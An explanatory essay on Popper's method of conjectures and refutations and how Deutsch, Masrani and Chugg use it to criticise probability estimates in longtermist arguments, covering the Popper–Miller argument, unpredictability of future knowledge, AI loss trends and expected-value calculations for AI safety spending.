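# Conjectures and refutations: Popper's method and its use against longtermist forecasting

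## What is the method of conjectures and refutations?

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave the name "conjectures and refutations" to his account of how knowledge grows, in which people guess at answers to problems and then try to show that the guesses are wrong. The physicist David Deutsch and the researchers Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg have used this account to criticize assigning probabilities to humanity's far future and to catastrophes from AI. They argue that such numbers are not knowledge. Their opponents reply that nobody can choose sensibly between actions without weighing how likely the outcomes are.

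A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Bayesian epistemology is the view that rational belief consists of credences that obey the axioms of probability, and that a rational person updates them by Bayes' theorem, p(h|e) = p(e|h) × p(h) / p(e), where p(h|e) is the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Strong longtermism is the view that the best options today are mainly those with the best effects on the very long-run future.

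### Guessing first, testing afterwards

Popper began from the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Science uses universal laws, but people have observed only a finite number of cases, and no finite set of cases logically implies a universal law. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) agreed with Hume on this point but denied that science needs to derive laws from observations. On his account, scientists guess laws and then use observations to test them.

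The method is workable because observations can refute a universal statement, although they can never verify one. A thousand white swans do not establish that all swans are white, but one black swan contradicts it. The refutation is a deduction: if a theory implies that something never happens, and it happens, the theory is false. Popper thought observations cannot make a universal law more probable either, and Bayesians disagree with him about this.

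He also thought induction was bad psychology. He once opened a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take a pencil, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked, naturally, what he wanted them to observe. People need a problem before they can look for anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the schema in which he later summed this up:

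P1 → TT → EE → P2

The method starts with a problem (P1). Someone proposes a tentative theory (TT) to solve it, attempts to eliminate errors (EE) expose the theory's faults, and this criticism leads to a new problem (P2), ideally a deeper one. Einstein's general relativity, which treats gravity as a bending of space-time, fits this pattern reasonably well. Newtonian mechanics had got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong (P1). Einstein's theory (TT) got it right, astronomers then tried to refute the theory by measuring how much the sun bends starlight (EE), and physicists were left with the problem of how to unite gravity with the other forces (P2).

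The starlight test greatly impressed Popper, who was then a student. As he recalled in *Science* (1957), a lecture that became the first chapter of his book, Einstein's theory implied that the sun attracts light, so stars close to the sun should appear to have moved slightly away from it. The sun's glare hides those stars by day, but Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed them during the eclipse of 1919, and a comparison with night photographs of the same stars showed the shift. Popper admired how risky the prediction was. Before Einstein, everyone would have expected a different result (a Newtonian who took light to consist of particles would have expected about half the shift), and photographs showing no shift would have refuted the theory.

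Many theories popular in Vienna in 1919 ran no such risk. Popper did voluntary work for the psychologist Alfred Adler, and once described to him a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case Adler's experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. He later illustrated the problem with two imaginary men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save it. A follower of Freud can explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, while a follower of Adler can explain both by feelings of inferiority. A theory that explains both men's actions equally well gets no support from either.

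Marx's theory of history failed in a different way, one more relevant to the debate over longtermist forecasting. Popper thought that its early predictions were testable and turned out false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until nothing could refute it.

Popper drew his criterion from these cases: a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. This property, falsifiability, is separate from truth. A false theory can be falsifiable, and an unfalsifiable idea may be true, suggestive, or testable a century later. Popper called a theory corroborated when it had passed severe tests, meaning tests of predictions that would have looked improbable without it. Corroboration describes a theory's past performance, not the probability that it is true. The formula he proposed for its degree runs from −1, for a refuted theory,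 to at most +1, whereas probabilities run from 0 to 1. His critics dispute whether such a record gives anyone a reason to act on the theory.

### When a prediction fails

Deducing a prediction from a theory requires auxiliary assumptions, including ones about the instruments and about what other objects are present. A failed test therefore shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes an example that Popper liked to use. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. They kept Newton's laws and questioned the assumption that they knew all the planets. They supposed that an unseen body was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it had to be, and found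 Neptune in 1846.

Popper conceded the logical point but thought it harmless to anyone who already regards all theories as guesses, because deciding which premise to blame is one more guess. Investigators take most of their background knowledge for granted while they test one piece of it, and they can test any other piece later. Often they can narrow down the fault because the failed prediction depended on only some of their assumptions. Popper also allowed scientists to save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, provided that the change yields new predictions which could themselves fail. The proposal of an unseen planet met that condition. Popper called rescues that don't meet it ad hoc, as when Marxists blamed the survival of capitalism on unspecified counter-revolutionaries.

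The rule is a good one, but it is a rule of conduct, not a theorem, and it weakens the asymmetry between verification and refutation that Popper started with. Richard Jeffrey, a Bayesian philosopher, objected that conclusive refutation is as hard to achieve as conclusive verification. Popper had already partly accepted this when he compared accepting an observation report to a jury's verdict, which the court may later revise. Imre Lakatos added that if astronomers had failed to find the extra planet they were looking for, they would have kept Newton's theory anyway because they had nothing better to replace it. This is consistent with Popper's method, since he never told scientists to drop a theory before they had a rival for it. He also recognized that the method needs some predictions to succeed, because after an unbroken run of failed theories, scientists would have no clue which assumptions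 to blame.

### Why Popper wanted improbable theories

Popper measured the content of a theory by how much it rules out. His illustration is about the weather. Let a be "It will rain on Friday" and b "It will be fine on Saturday". The conjunction ab rules out everything that a rules out, and a wet Saturday besides. Writing Ct for content and p for probability,

Ct(a) ≤ Ct(ab) ≥ Ct(b)

p(a) ≥ p(ab) ≤ p(b)

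Suppose that rain on Friday has probability 0.5, and that a fine Saturday has probability 0.6 whatever happens on Friday. The probability of both is 0.3. A forecaster who predicts more has a smaller chance of being right, while the prediction that it will either rain on Friday or not is certain to be true because it has no content. Popper saw the same pattern in the history of physics, where Newton's theory replaced those of Kepler and Galileo. It covered more than they did and was, in this logical sense, less probable. Popper concluded that if science seeks content, it cannot also seek high probability.

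The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A Bayesian can want theories that are both bold and as probable as the evidence permits, just as a buyer can want a large house at a low price while knowing that larger houses usually cost more. The inequality compares a theory only with a weaker part of itself, so it doesn't settle how to choose between two rivals of similar content, and a credence might be just what one needs for that choice.

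Popper wanted more than content, since a self-contradiction rules out everything. He wanted theories closer to the truth, and he tried to define this closeness, which he called verisimilitude, by comparing theories' consequences. On his definition, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing any true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory on this definition. For the main step, suppose that a false theory has a true consequence that its rival lacks. Joining that truth to any falsehood the theory implies produces a new false consequence that the rival also lacks. Popper admitted the mistake and kept verisimilitude as a rough guide. The failure was awkward because he had wanted the definition mainly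 for theories already known to be false, and he regarded Newton's as one of them.

Popper also objected to using probability to choose between rival hypotheses. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) restates this objection with two hypotheses about swans. The first is that all swans are white. The second is that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. The observers never leave Raleigh, so both hypotheses imply every observation they will ever make. Bayes' theorem therefore raises both probabilities by the same factor, and whichever hypothesis started out more probable always remains so. Popper called this result "shattering". He also gave an example from physics, Newton's theory against Einstein's on the evidence of 1917, which he thought fit both theories equally.

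That case is shaky because Mercury's orbit already favoured Einstein. The general result is also less damaging than it sounds. If two theories predict the same observations, those observations give neither a Bayesian nor a follower of Popper a reason to switch. The theories disagreed about what the eclipse photographs would show, so the photographs do change the ratio of credences. Starting credences still settle the matter wherever no test has yet distinguished the rivals, which is troubling for forecasts that can't be tested for centuries.

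### The Popper–Miller argument

In 1983 Popper tried for something more final. Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, a two-page paper in *Nature*, set out to show that evidence never gives inductive support to anything, even when it raises a probability. Define the support that e gives to h as the rise in its probability:

s(h, e) = p(h|e) − p(h)

Any hypothesis h is logically equivalent to the conjunction of two weaker claims, "h or e" and "h or not-e". Anyone who knows e can deduce "h or e", so there is nothing inductive in that one. The other claim, "h or not-e", is what has to be added to e to get h back, and Popper and Miller took it to be the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. At least one of the two claims is true whatever happens, which means that p(h) = p(h or e) + p(h or not-e) − 1. The same holds once e is given, so the support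 divides neatly:

s(h, e) = s(h or e, e) + s(h or not-e, e)

The first term equals 1 − p(h or e), which is never negative. The second equals −(1 − p(e)) × (1 − p(h|e)), which is never positive.

A die makes this concrete. Let h be "the die shows six" and e "the die shows an even number".

| Claim | Faces that make it true | Probability before | Probability given "even" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
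| h | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |
| h or e | 2, 4, 6 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| h or not-e | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The total is 1/6 = 1/2 − 1/3. Learning that the number is even doubles the probability of a six, but all of the increase comes from the claim that "even" already implies, while the remainder becomes less probable. Because the second term is never positive for any h and e, Popper and Miller called the result "completely devastating" to the idea that probability captures induction, in a passage that Martin and colleagues quote.

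Bayesians accept the algebra but deny that "h or not-e" is the part of h that goes beyond e. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, a critical review of the exchange, identifies this as the weak point, because most of what follows from h follows from neither claim alone, only from the two together. For example, "the die shows more than three" follows from "six", but from neither "even" nor "odd or six". It goes beyond the evidence, yet its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when we learn that the number is even.

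Popper and Miller replied to such examples that there is always some deductive overlap between hypothesis and evidence. Here, "more than three" and "even" both imply that the die shows neither one nor three. This is true, but it defends a different claim from the one under attack. Popper and Miller also challenged their critics to find a better definition of what goes beyond the evidence, and some tried. In 1994 Colin Howson and Allan Franklin wrote that philosophers had "almost uniformly rejected" the original definition. Popper's ally Donald Gillies called the first term "deductive support", but it can be positive even when the evidence refutes the hypothesis. If h is "the die shows three", the evidence "even" refutes h, yet the first term is +1/3.

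In any case, a Bayesian needs only the total support that the evidence gives a hypothesis. A gambler who learns that a die has landed on an even number should pay up to twice as much as before for a ticket on six, however the hypothesis is divided into parts. So the proof does not rule out learning by updating probabilities, and a critic of credences about the far future needs a different argument.

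### Deutsch's amendment

Deutsch accepts most of Popper's account but thinks testability is too weak a requirement. In his TED talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch (2009) asked why people made little progress for tens of thousands of years, while they understood the world through myths, and then transformed it within a few centuries. Testability cannot be the whole difference. Many myths are testable, as the blogger manuelmoeg (2009) recorded in notes on the talk, and when one fails its test, the teller changes a detail and keeps telling it.

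Deutsch's example is the Greek myth that explains winter. Persephone has to spend part of each year in the underworld, and her mother Demeter's grief brings the cold. A traveller could refute this by going south and finding summer there. But the refutation would achieve very little, because a storyteller can change almost anything in the myth and keep its conclusion. *Hard-to-Vary Explanations* summarises the problem: any god could have played Persephone's part, and any deal could have sent her to the underworld. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and away for the other half. Nobody can adjust that explanation to give both hemispheres winter in the same month. Deutsch's general criterion is that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain.

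Deutsch's criterion is stricter than Popper's rule against ad hoc rescues, which applies once a test has failed. Deutsch's criterion applies before any test, so it lets people reject countless testable but arbitrary claims without testing them.

Some Bayesians think they already had the hard-to-vary criterion. The forum post *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* translates it into Bayes' theorem. A precise theory gives a tiny probability to observations it cannot explain, so it becomes much less probable if they occur, while an accommodating theory has to spread its probability over many outcomes. If one theory puts 0.9 on a single outcome and a vaguer one puts 0.1 on each of ten, the outcome the precise theory predicts favours it by nine to one. Others reduce the criterion to simplicity. In a forum thread about the talk, *David Deutsch*, one participant replied with the sentence "Everyone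 just acts in his own interest", which is simple but is a bad explanation by Deutsch's standard, because anyone can stretch it to fit any act.

The translation handles that sentence well, but it handles a patched myth less well. Suppose a storyteller revises Persephone's travels until they predict exactly the same seasons as the tilt of the Earth's axis. Observing the seasons can't then distinguish the two accounts, so a Bayesian has to give the myth a low prior. Deutsch instead criticises the myth as an explanation, because nothing about the seasons calls for a goddess. Both verdicts rest on judgement, and nobody has a scale for how hard an explanation is to vary. A commenter under the post *the worldview of david deutsch* fairly summarises his position as an objection to the idea that science consists of updating numbers, not to Bayes' theorem. Deutsch thinks that explanations should be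 judged by criticism and that a probability is uninformative without a good explanation behind it. His view is a serious challenge to forecasts of a future that depends on knowledge nobody has yet created.

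## Does the growth of knowledge make the far future unpredictable?

Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of human history, because it depends on knowledge that people have not yet created. His target was historicism, his name for the view that social science should predict history and can do so by finding its laws or trends. He gave the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes at length. It has five steps:

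1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science that predicts historical development as physics predicts motion.
5. The main aim of historicism is therefore misconceived.

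Popper called the second step decisive. People cannot know today what they will learn only tomorrow. Masrani illustrates this with a story from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*, in which someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and is aghast to realize that he has just invented it.

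Popper applied the argument to historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and he accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. The third step needs this limit because an outcome can stay the same whatever people discover. For example, we can safely predict that more than half a million medical papers will be published next year without knowing what they will report.

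### The proof about predictors

Popper published the proof of the second step in *The Open Universe* (1982) and credited the technique to Alan Turing. The proof concerns a predictor, either a scientist or a calculating machine, that has the true laws of nature and all the data it needs, and never makes a mistake. Popper argued that even this predictor cannot work out today a result that it will reach only tomorrow. It would have to calculate what its own calculations will produce, and calculating takes time. If it follows its own calculations step by step, it gets the answer no earlier than it would have reached the result anyway. If it had the answer today, the answer would be one of today's results. Adding more predictors doesn't help, because a group of predictors that exchange results is itself a larger predictor. Popper regarded a society of scientists as such a group.

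An outside observer with a faster machine might still foresee what a society will discover. Humanity has no such observer, and if one published its forecasts, people would learn of the discoveries earlier than forecast.

The proof is convincing about the content of discoveries, but it allows many other forecasts. Suppose a computer is about to multiply two 100-digit numbers. Nobody has the product yet, but anyone can work out that it will have 199 or 200 digits, and an engineer can estimate how long the computer will take. If someone picked the numbers at random, the product has a 3/4 probability of being even, since it is odd only when both numbers are odd. So people can forecast the timing of a future result and put a probability on one of its properties without knowing the result.

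A beginner can forecast that a strong chess engine will beat a grandmaster, even though foreseeing its every move would require being able to play as well as the engine. Chess ratings turn past results into forecasts of this kind. A player rated d points above the opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, or about 0.91 for a lead of 400 points. A commenter on Masrani's earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, *A case against strong longtermism*, similarly argued that the host of a Christmas party can estimate how many guests will come without predicting what any of them will shout.

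Popper's proof therefore neither rules out nor provides probabilities for when discoveries will arrive or what effects they will have. The chess forecast rests on thousands of games played under fixed rules, whereas people can invent new things during the period a long-term forecast covers.

### Prediction and prophecy

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper described historicists as asking why sociology shouldn't be able to predict revolutions if astronomy can predict eclipses. He answered in "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", a chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*. Ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. For example, the water in a kettle will boil if someone heats it enough. Astronomers can make an unconditional prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, because the solar system repeats its motions and empty space isolates it from most disturbances. Few systems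 meet these conditions, and societies certainly don't. Popper called an unconditional forecast of history a prophecy.

Deutsch uses "prophecy" for any claim to know what depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he applied the word to the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation had a 50% chance of surviving the twenty-first century. He contrasted this with Russian roulette, where a player with one bullet in six chambers can calculate the odds and no later idea will change them. The fate of civilisation depends on dangers and defences that people have yet to think of. Deutsch pointed out that people who speculated about the twentieth century in 1900 did not consider the internet or nuclear power at all, even as improbable developments.

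Deutsch goes too far in concluding that the possible outcomes are unknown, let alone their probabilities. "Civilisation survives the century" and "civilisation does not survive the century" together cover every possible future, including those with inventions nobody can imagine today. He has a better argument when he asks why Rees chose 50% and not 5% or 95%, since Rees had no chambers to count. But that objection is to a poorly supported number, and it applies equally to a confident forecast of survival, which Deutsch doesn't make. In *David Deutsch*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast Strange Loop, he said that progress is not inevitable and that there is no limit to the size of the errors people can make, including ones that destroy their whole culture.

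Popper had a personal reason to distrust prophecy, as he had briefly been a communist in his youth. He told the interviewer Giancarlo Bosetti that the doctrine had been a trap, because if science shows that socialism must come, anyone who resists it shares the blame for the deaths along the way. Masrani thinks longtermism is a similar trap, because its followers feel obliged to put a glorious future ahead of present suffering. The worry about neglecting the present is fair, but the comparison is not quite fair, because communists believed their future was inevitable, whereas longtermists such as the philosopher Toby Ord work on the risk of extinction because they think humanity might not survive.

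### Are climate forecasts different in kind?

Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, replied on the forum to Masrani's use of Popper. According to Masrani's summary, Daniel allowed that the proof might hold for some technical sense of "predict", but argued that economic and technological development are unpredictable in that sense too, and nobody concludes that governments should stop planning. His main point was that climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind". It may be harder to forecast when dangerous AI will arrive than what the climate will be in 2100, but people can use laws and trends in both cases. For example, they can estimate what a computer as powerful as a brain would cost in a given year if the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling roughly every two years (Moore's law). Daniel added that a forecast of warming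 by 2100 isn't much use if AI kills everyone in 2050.

Masrani answered that climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts, because they rest on laws and AI forecasts rest on trends. Climate scientists use the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which gives the amount of water vapour that air can hold at each temperature. Laws like these hold everywhere and always, which is why astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, and that Desdemona and Cressida, two moons of Uranus, will collide in about a million years. But trends stop, so a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Popper thought the central mistake of historicism was to treat trends as if they were laws. He accused historicists of a "poverty of imagination", because they could not imagine the conditions under which their favourite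 trend would disappear.

The distinction is sound, but climate forecasts belong partly on each side of it. Scientists can use physics to calculate how much warming will follow from a given amount of emissions, but how much people emit will depend on what they invent, from better batteries to ways of removing carbon from the air. For this reason the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works with scenarios. In its 2021 report, the best estimates of warming above the 1850–1900 level by 2081–2100 range from 1.4 °C in the scenario with the lowest emissions to 4.4 °C in the one with the highest. The IPCC does not say how likely each scenario is. These are conditional predictions of the kind that Popper accepted, but the temperature in 2100 still depends on future knowledge. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch argued that even the Sun's distant future depends partly on whether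 our descendants learn to alter it.

Masrani partly concedes this himself. In an appendix that draws on the statistician Nate Silver, he calls climate predictions eighty or a hundred years ahead basically meaningless. He trusts only modest findings, such as that more greenhouse gas means more warming. He also cites a 2008 survey in which just 19% of climate scientists thought computer models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead. If he is right, a forecast of the climate in 2100 is a poor example of what can be predicted from laws, and Daniel's comparison looks better than Masrani allows.

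Daniel's statement about Moore's law was also conditional. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that Masrani cites as a failed extrapolation, reached a conditional conclusion too. It said that collapse would follow if growth trends did not change, and that people could change them. Popper accepted that trends exist and that some have explanations. A trend with an explanation lasts as long as the conditions behind it, so a forecaster has to ask what keeps it going and what might end it.

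Masrani is still right that climate scientists have a well-tested theory of how emissions cause warming, while nobody has a comparable theory of how more computing power would lead to an AI that kills everyone. Saying that the two cases "differ in degree" understates this important gap, because the whole middle of the AI argument is missing.

### A trend that broke upwards

Masrani called "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a "completely nonsensical" prediction, unlike "the sun will not explode tomorrow". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. MacIntyre's story doesn't make the AGI prediction nonsensical, because people can say what a machine should do long before they know how to build it, as they did for centuries with flying machines. The hard part is predicting when they will learn how. Wilbur Wright recalled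 telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 provide a good test of what happens to trends. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it does on text it has not seen:

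L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

Researchers had found fairly regular trends in loss. Their scaling laws have roughly the form L(C) = L₀ + A × C^(−α), where C is the computing power used in training and L₀, A and α are positive constants. Each time C grows by the same factor, the second term shrinks by the same fraction. If that term starts at 1.00 and loses a fifth each year, it falls by 0.20 in the first year, 0.16 in the second and 0.128 in the third. If computing power grows at a steady rate, loss should therefore improve by less each year.

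The opposite happened at OpenAI, where pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for the research organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

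People disagree about the reason. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the slow period was unusual, and the company has been catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

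If the break is real, Masrani was right that trends don't last. But his examples were all trends that people expected to continue and that stopped, whereas this one sped up. The argument that trends can break at any time doesn't favor a stall in AI over a takeoff. Likewise, the prediction that "we will not have AGI in the next 50 years" depends on future knowledge just as much as the one Masrani called nonsensical.

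A forecaster can also predict loss and still miss what matters most. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Popper would have recognised the problem, since the curve predicts a quantity but not what the models will discover or do.

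### Does a proof explain anything?

Deutsch has a separate reason to dismiss forecasts that extrapolate from today's AI. He doesn't think it is leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI). On Strange Loop he praised large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and said they had perhaps doubled his writing speed. He expects them to accelerate progress greatly, as printing and the internet did. But he called them "nothing like" an AGI, which in his view would be a person, able to create new explanations and choose its own problems. He said nobody understands such a program even in principle. The first sign of an AGI would therefore be a theory of what general intelligence is, rather than an impressive machine.

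Deutsch added that people will understand it one day. That is an undated forecast about future knowledge. He bases the forecast on the theory that brains and computers can perform the same computations, which implies that the right program must be possible. This is a reasonable way to forecast, and it suggests that his ban on prophecy can't cover every statement about what people will discover.

Deutsch has also said what would change his mind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

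Nobody has solved quantum gravity, but on November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

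Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A group of skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt on the hypothesis. Claude did prove that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann thought, up from 41.6%. The company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof, and the November proof may well use different ones.

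The result refutes the crudest version of the claim that AI creates no knowledge. The forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, which draws on Deutsch, describes language models as remixing their training data. Claude can't have copied this proof from its training data, because nobody had published one. Deutsch also can't set the result aside on the grounds that it is mathematics, because in the interview *Deutsch Files III* he denied that proof is on a different level from our other conjectural knowledge.

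Still, a proof can establish that a statement is true without making clear why. For example, the first k odd numbers always add up to a square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Algebra proves this, since adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, to k² gives (k + 1)². A child can see why it works by laying out pebbles, because each odd number fits around two sides of the previous square and makes a bigger one. The proof checker Lean would accept the algebra, or a version of it a thousand times longer.

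So far mathematicians have little more than the checked steps of the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge, who admits that he "can't produce anything readable". Alpöge expects most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium problem, calls the announcement historic but says in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the road to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The proof also falls short of the test that Deutsch and Altman agreed on, because people posed the problem.

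Mathematicians may be able to settle the rest by reading the proof. In March, Tao said that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the 17 million lines contain a new idea, and Claude may have helped create it. If mathematicians find only a very long chain of familiar techniques, Tao was wrong about what the problem required, and Deutsch's claim will have survived a severe test.

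## Can expected values be calculated for the far future?

Much of the dispute about longtermism goes back to one calculation. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, an Oxford working paper that they first circulated in 2019, imagined a philanthropist, Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to spend it wherever it will most improve the world. They began by estimating how many people are still to come. They gave civilisation a 1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years (10^7 centuries), and they assumed 10 billion people per century. The expected number of future people is then

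0.01 × 10^7 × 10^10 = 10^15

They next supposed that $1 billion of well-targeted grants could lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. If the effect is proportional to the spending, Shivani's $10,000 buys one 100,000th of that reduction, and the number of lives she saves in expectation is

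10^15 × 10^−5 × 10^−5 = 10^5

Malaria nets save one life for about $3,500, so the same gift would save about three people if she spent it on nets.

If a sceptic makes the credence in the AI grants 100 times smaller, Shivani still saves 1,000 lives in expectation. Ben Chugg made this point in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* (2020). He wrote that AI safety would then be "more than twice as effective" as bed nets, but on the draft's figures it would be about 350 times as effective.

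The huge number of future people matters less in this example than it seems to. If the 0.001% figure is right, the AI gift beats nets as long as more than about 29 billion people are still to come, which would take less than three centuries at 10 billion per century. So a critic should examine the 0.001% figure most closely.

### Numbers that anyone can change

Masrani (2020) and Chugg objected that nothing could refute an argument of this kind. If someone offers a tiny credence, a longtermist can restore the conclusion by assuming more future people. Chugg compared this to an astrologer's promise that struggle lies ahead. Masrani added that anyone could turn the method against work on existential risk by inventing a class of "super x-risks" with even more at stake.

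Falsifiability is the wrong standard for the expected value calculation, which only works out what follows from its inputs. Popper thought that observations cannot refute philosophical theories in general, but that people can still criticise these theories by asking whether they solve the problems they address. But it is fair to ask whether Greaves and MacAskill would accept any inputs that counted against their conclusion.

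Greaves and MacAskill's revision of *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) helps to answer this. They narrowed the thesis to the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society or donor spends money and which career a graduate chooses. They also dropped a sentence that both critics had quoted with alarm, which said that people evaluating actions can often "simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years. The Global Priorities Institute (2021), which published the paper, also listed new sections on cluelessness (the worry that nobody can tell how their actions will affect the far future) and fanaticism (the worry about chasing tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs).

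They also replaced the single figure of 10^15 with three estimates of the expected number of future beings: a main estimate of 10^24, a low one of 10^18, and a restricted one of 10^14, which excludes space settlement and conscious computer programs. Nets now cost about $4,000 per life saved, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Spending the same $100 on other risks gives the following results.

| Lives saved per $100, in expectation | Main (10^24) | Low (10^18) | Restricted (10^14) |
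|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, bed nets easily beat asteroid detection and narrowly beat pandemic prevention. Greaves and MacAskill report both results, so they are not simply adjusting the numbers to favor their case. But AI safety is then the only one of their longtermist options that beats bed nets, and they admit they have no hard quantitative evidence about how much good spending on it does.

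In the revision they derive the 0.001%, which they had only assumed in 2019. They take a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and estimate, on their own judgement, that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives exactly 0.001%. The 0.1% is cautious compared with a survey of 352 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from human-level AI was 5%.

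Greaves and MacAskill have "some sympathy" with the charge of arbitrariness, but they argue that a person would need strange credences to escape the conclusion. Suppose there will be 10^14 future people, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that risk. Spending on AI safety would then save only 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than spending on bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill find that combination of credences unreasonable, but acknowledge that others dispute this. Oxford University Press published their paper in September 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*.

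### Guesses and measurements

Masrani's other complaint was that Shivani compares unlike things. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, bases its figure for nets on data about malaria and the effects of nets, but nobody has measured how much a grant reduces the risk from AI. As Masrani put it, "all probabilities are not created equal", even when they go into the same formula. Chugg conceded that the difference is one of degree, but said that each degree adds subjectivity and deserves more scepticism.

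Linch, a commenter on Chugg's post, suggested judging people's credences by their record on other questions. That works for forecasts of 20% or 70%, but Linch conceded that checking becomes more or less meaningless at some lower probability, possibly already at one in a thousand. Checking a forecaster's one-in-100,000 claims would require collecting several hundred thousand of them and seeing whether a handful came true.

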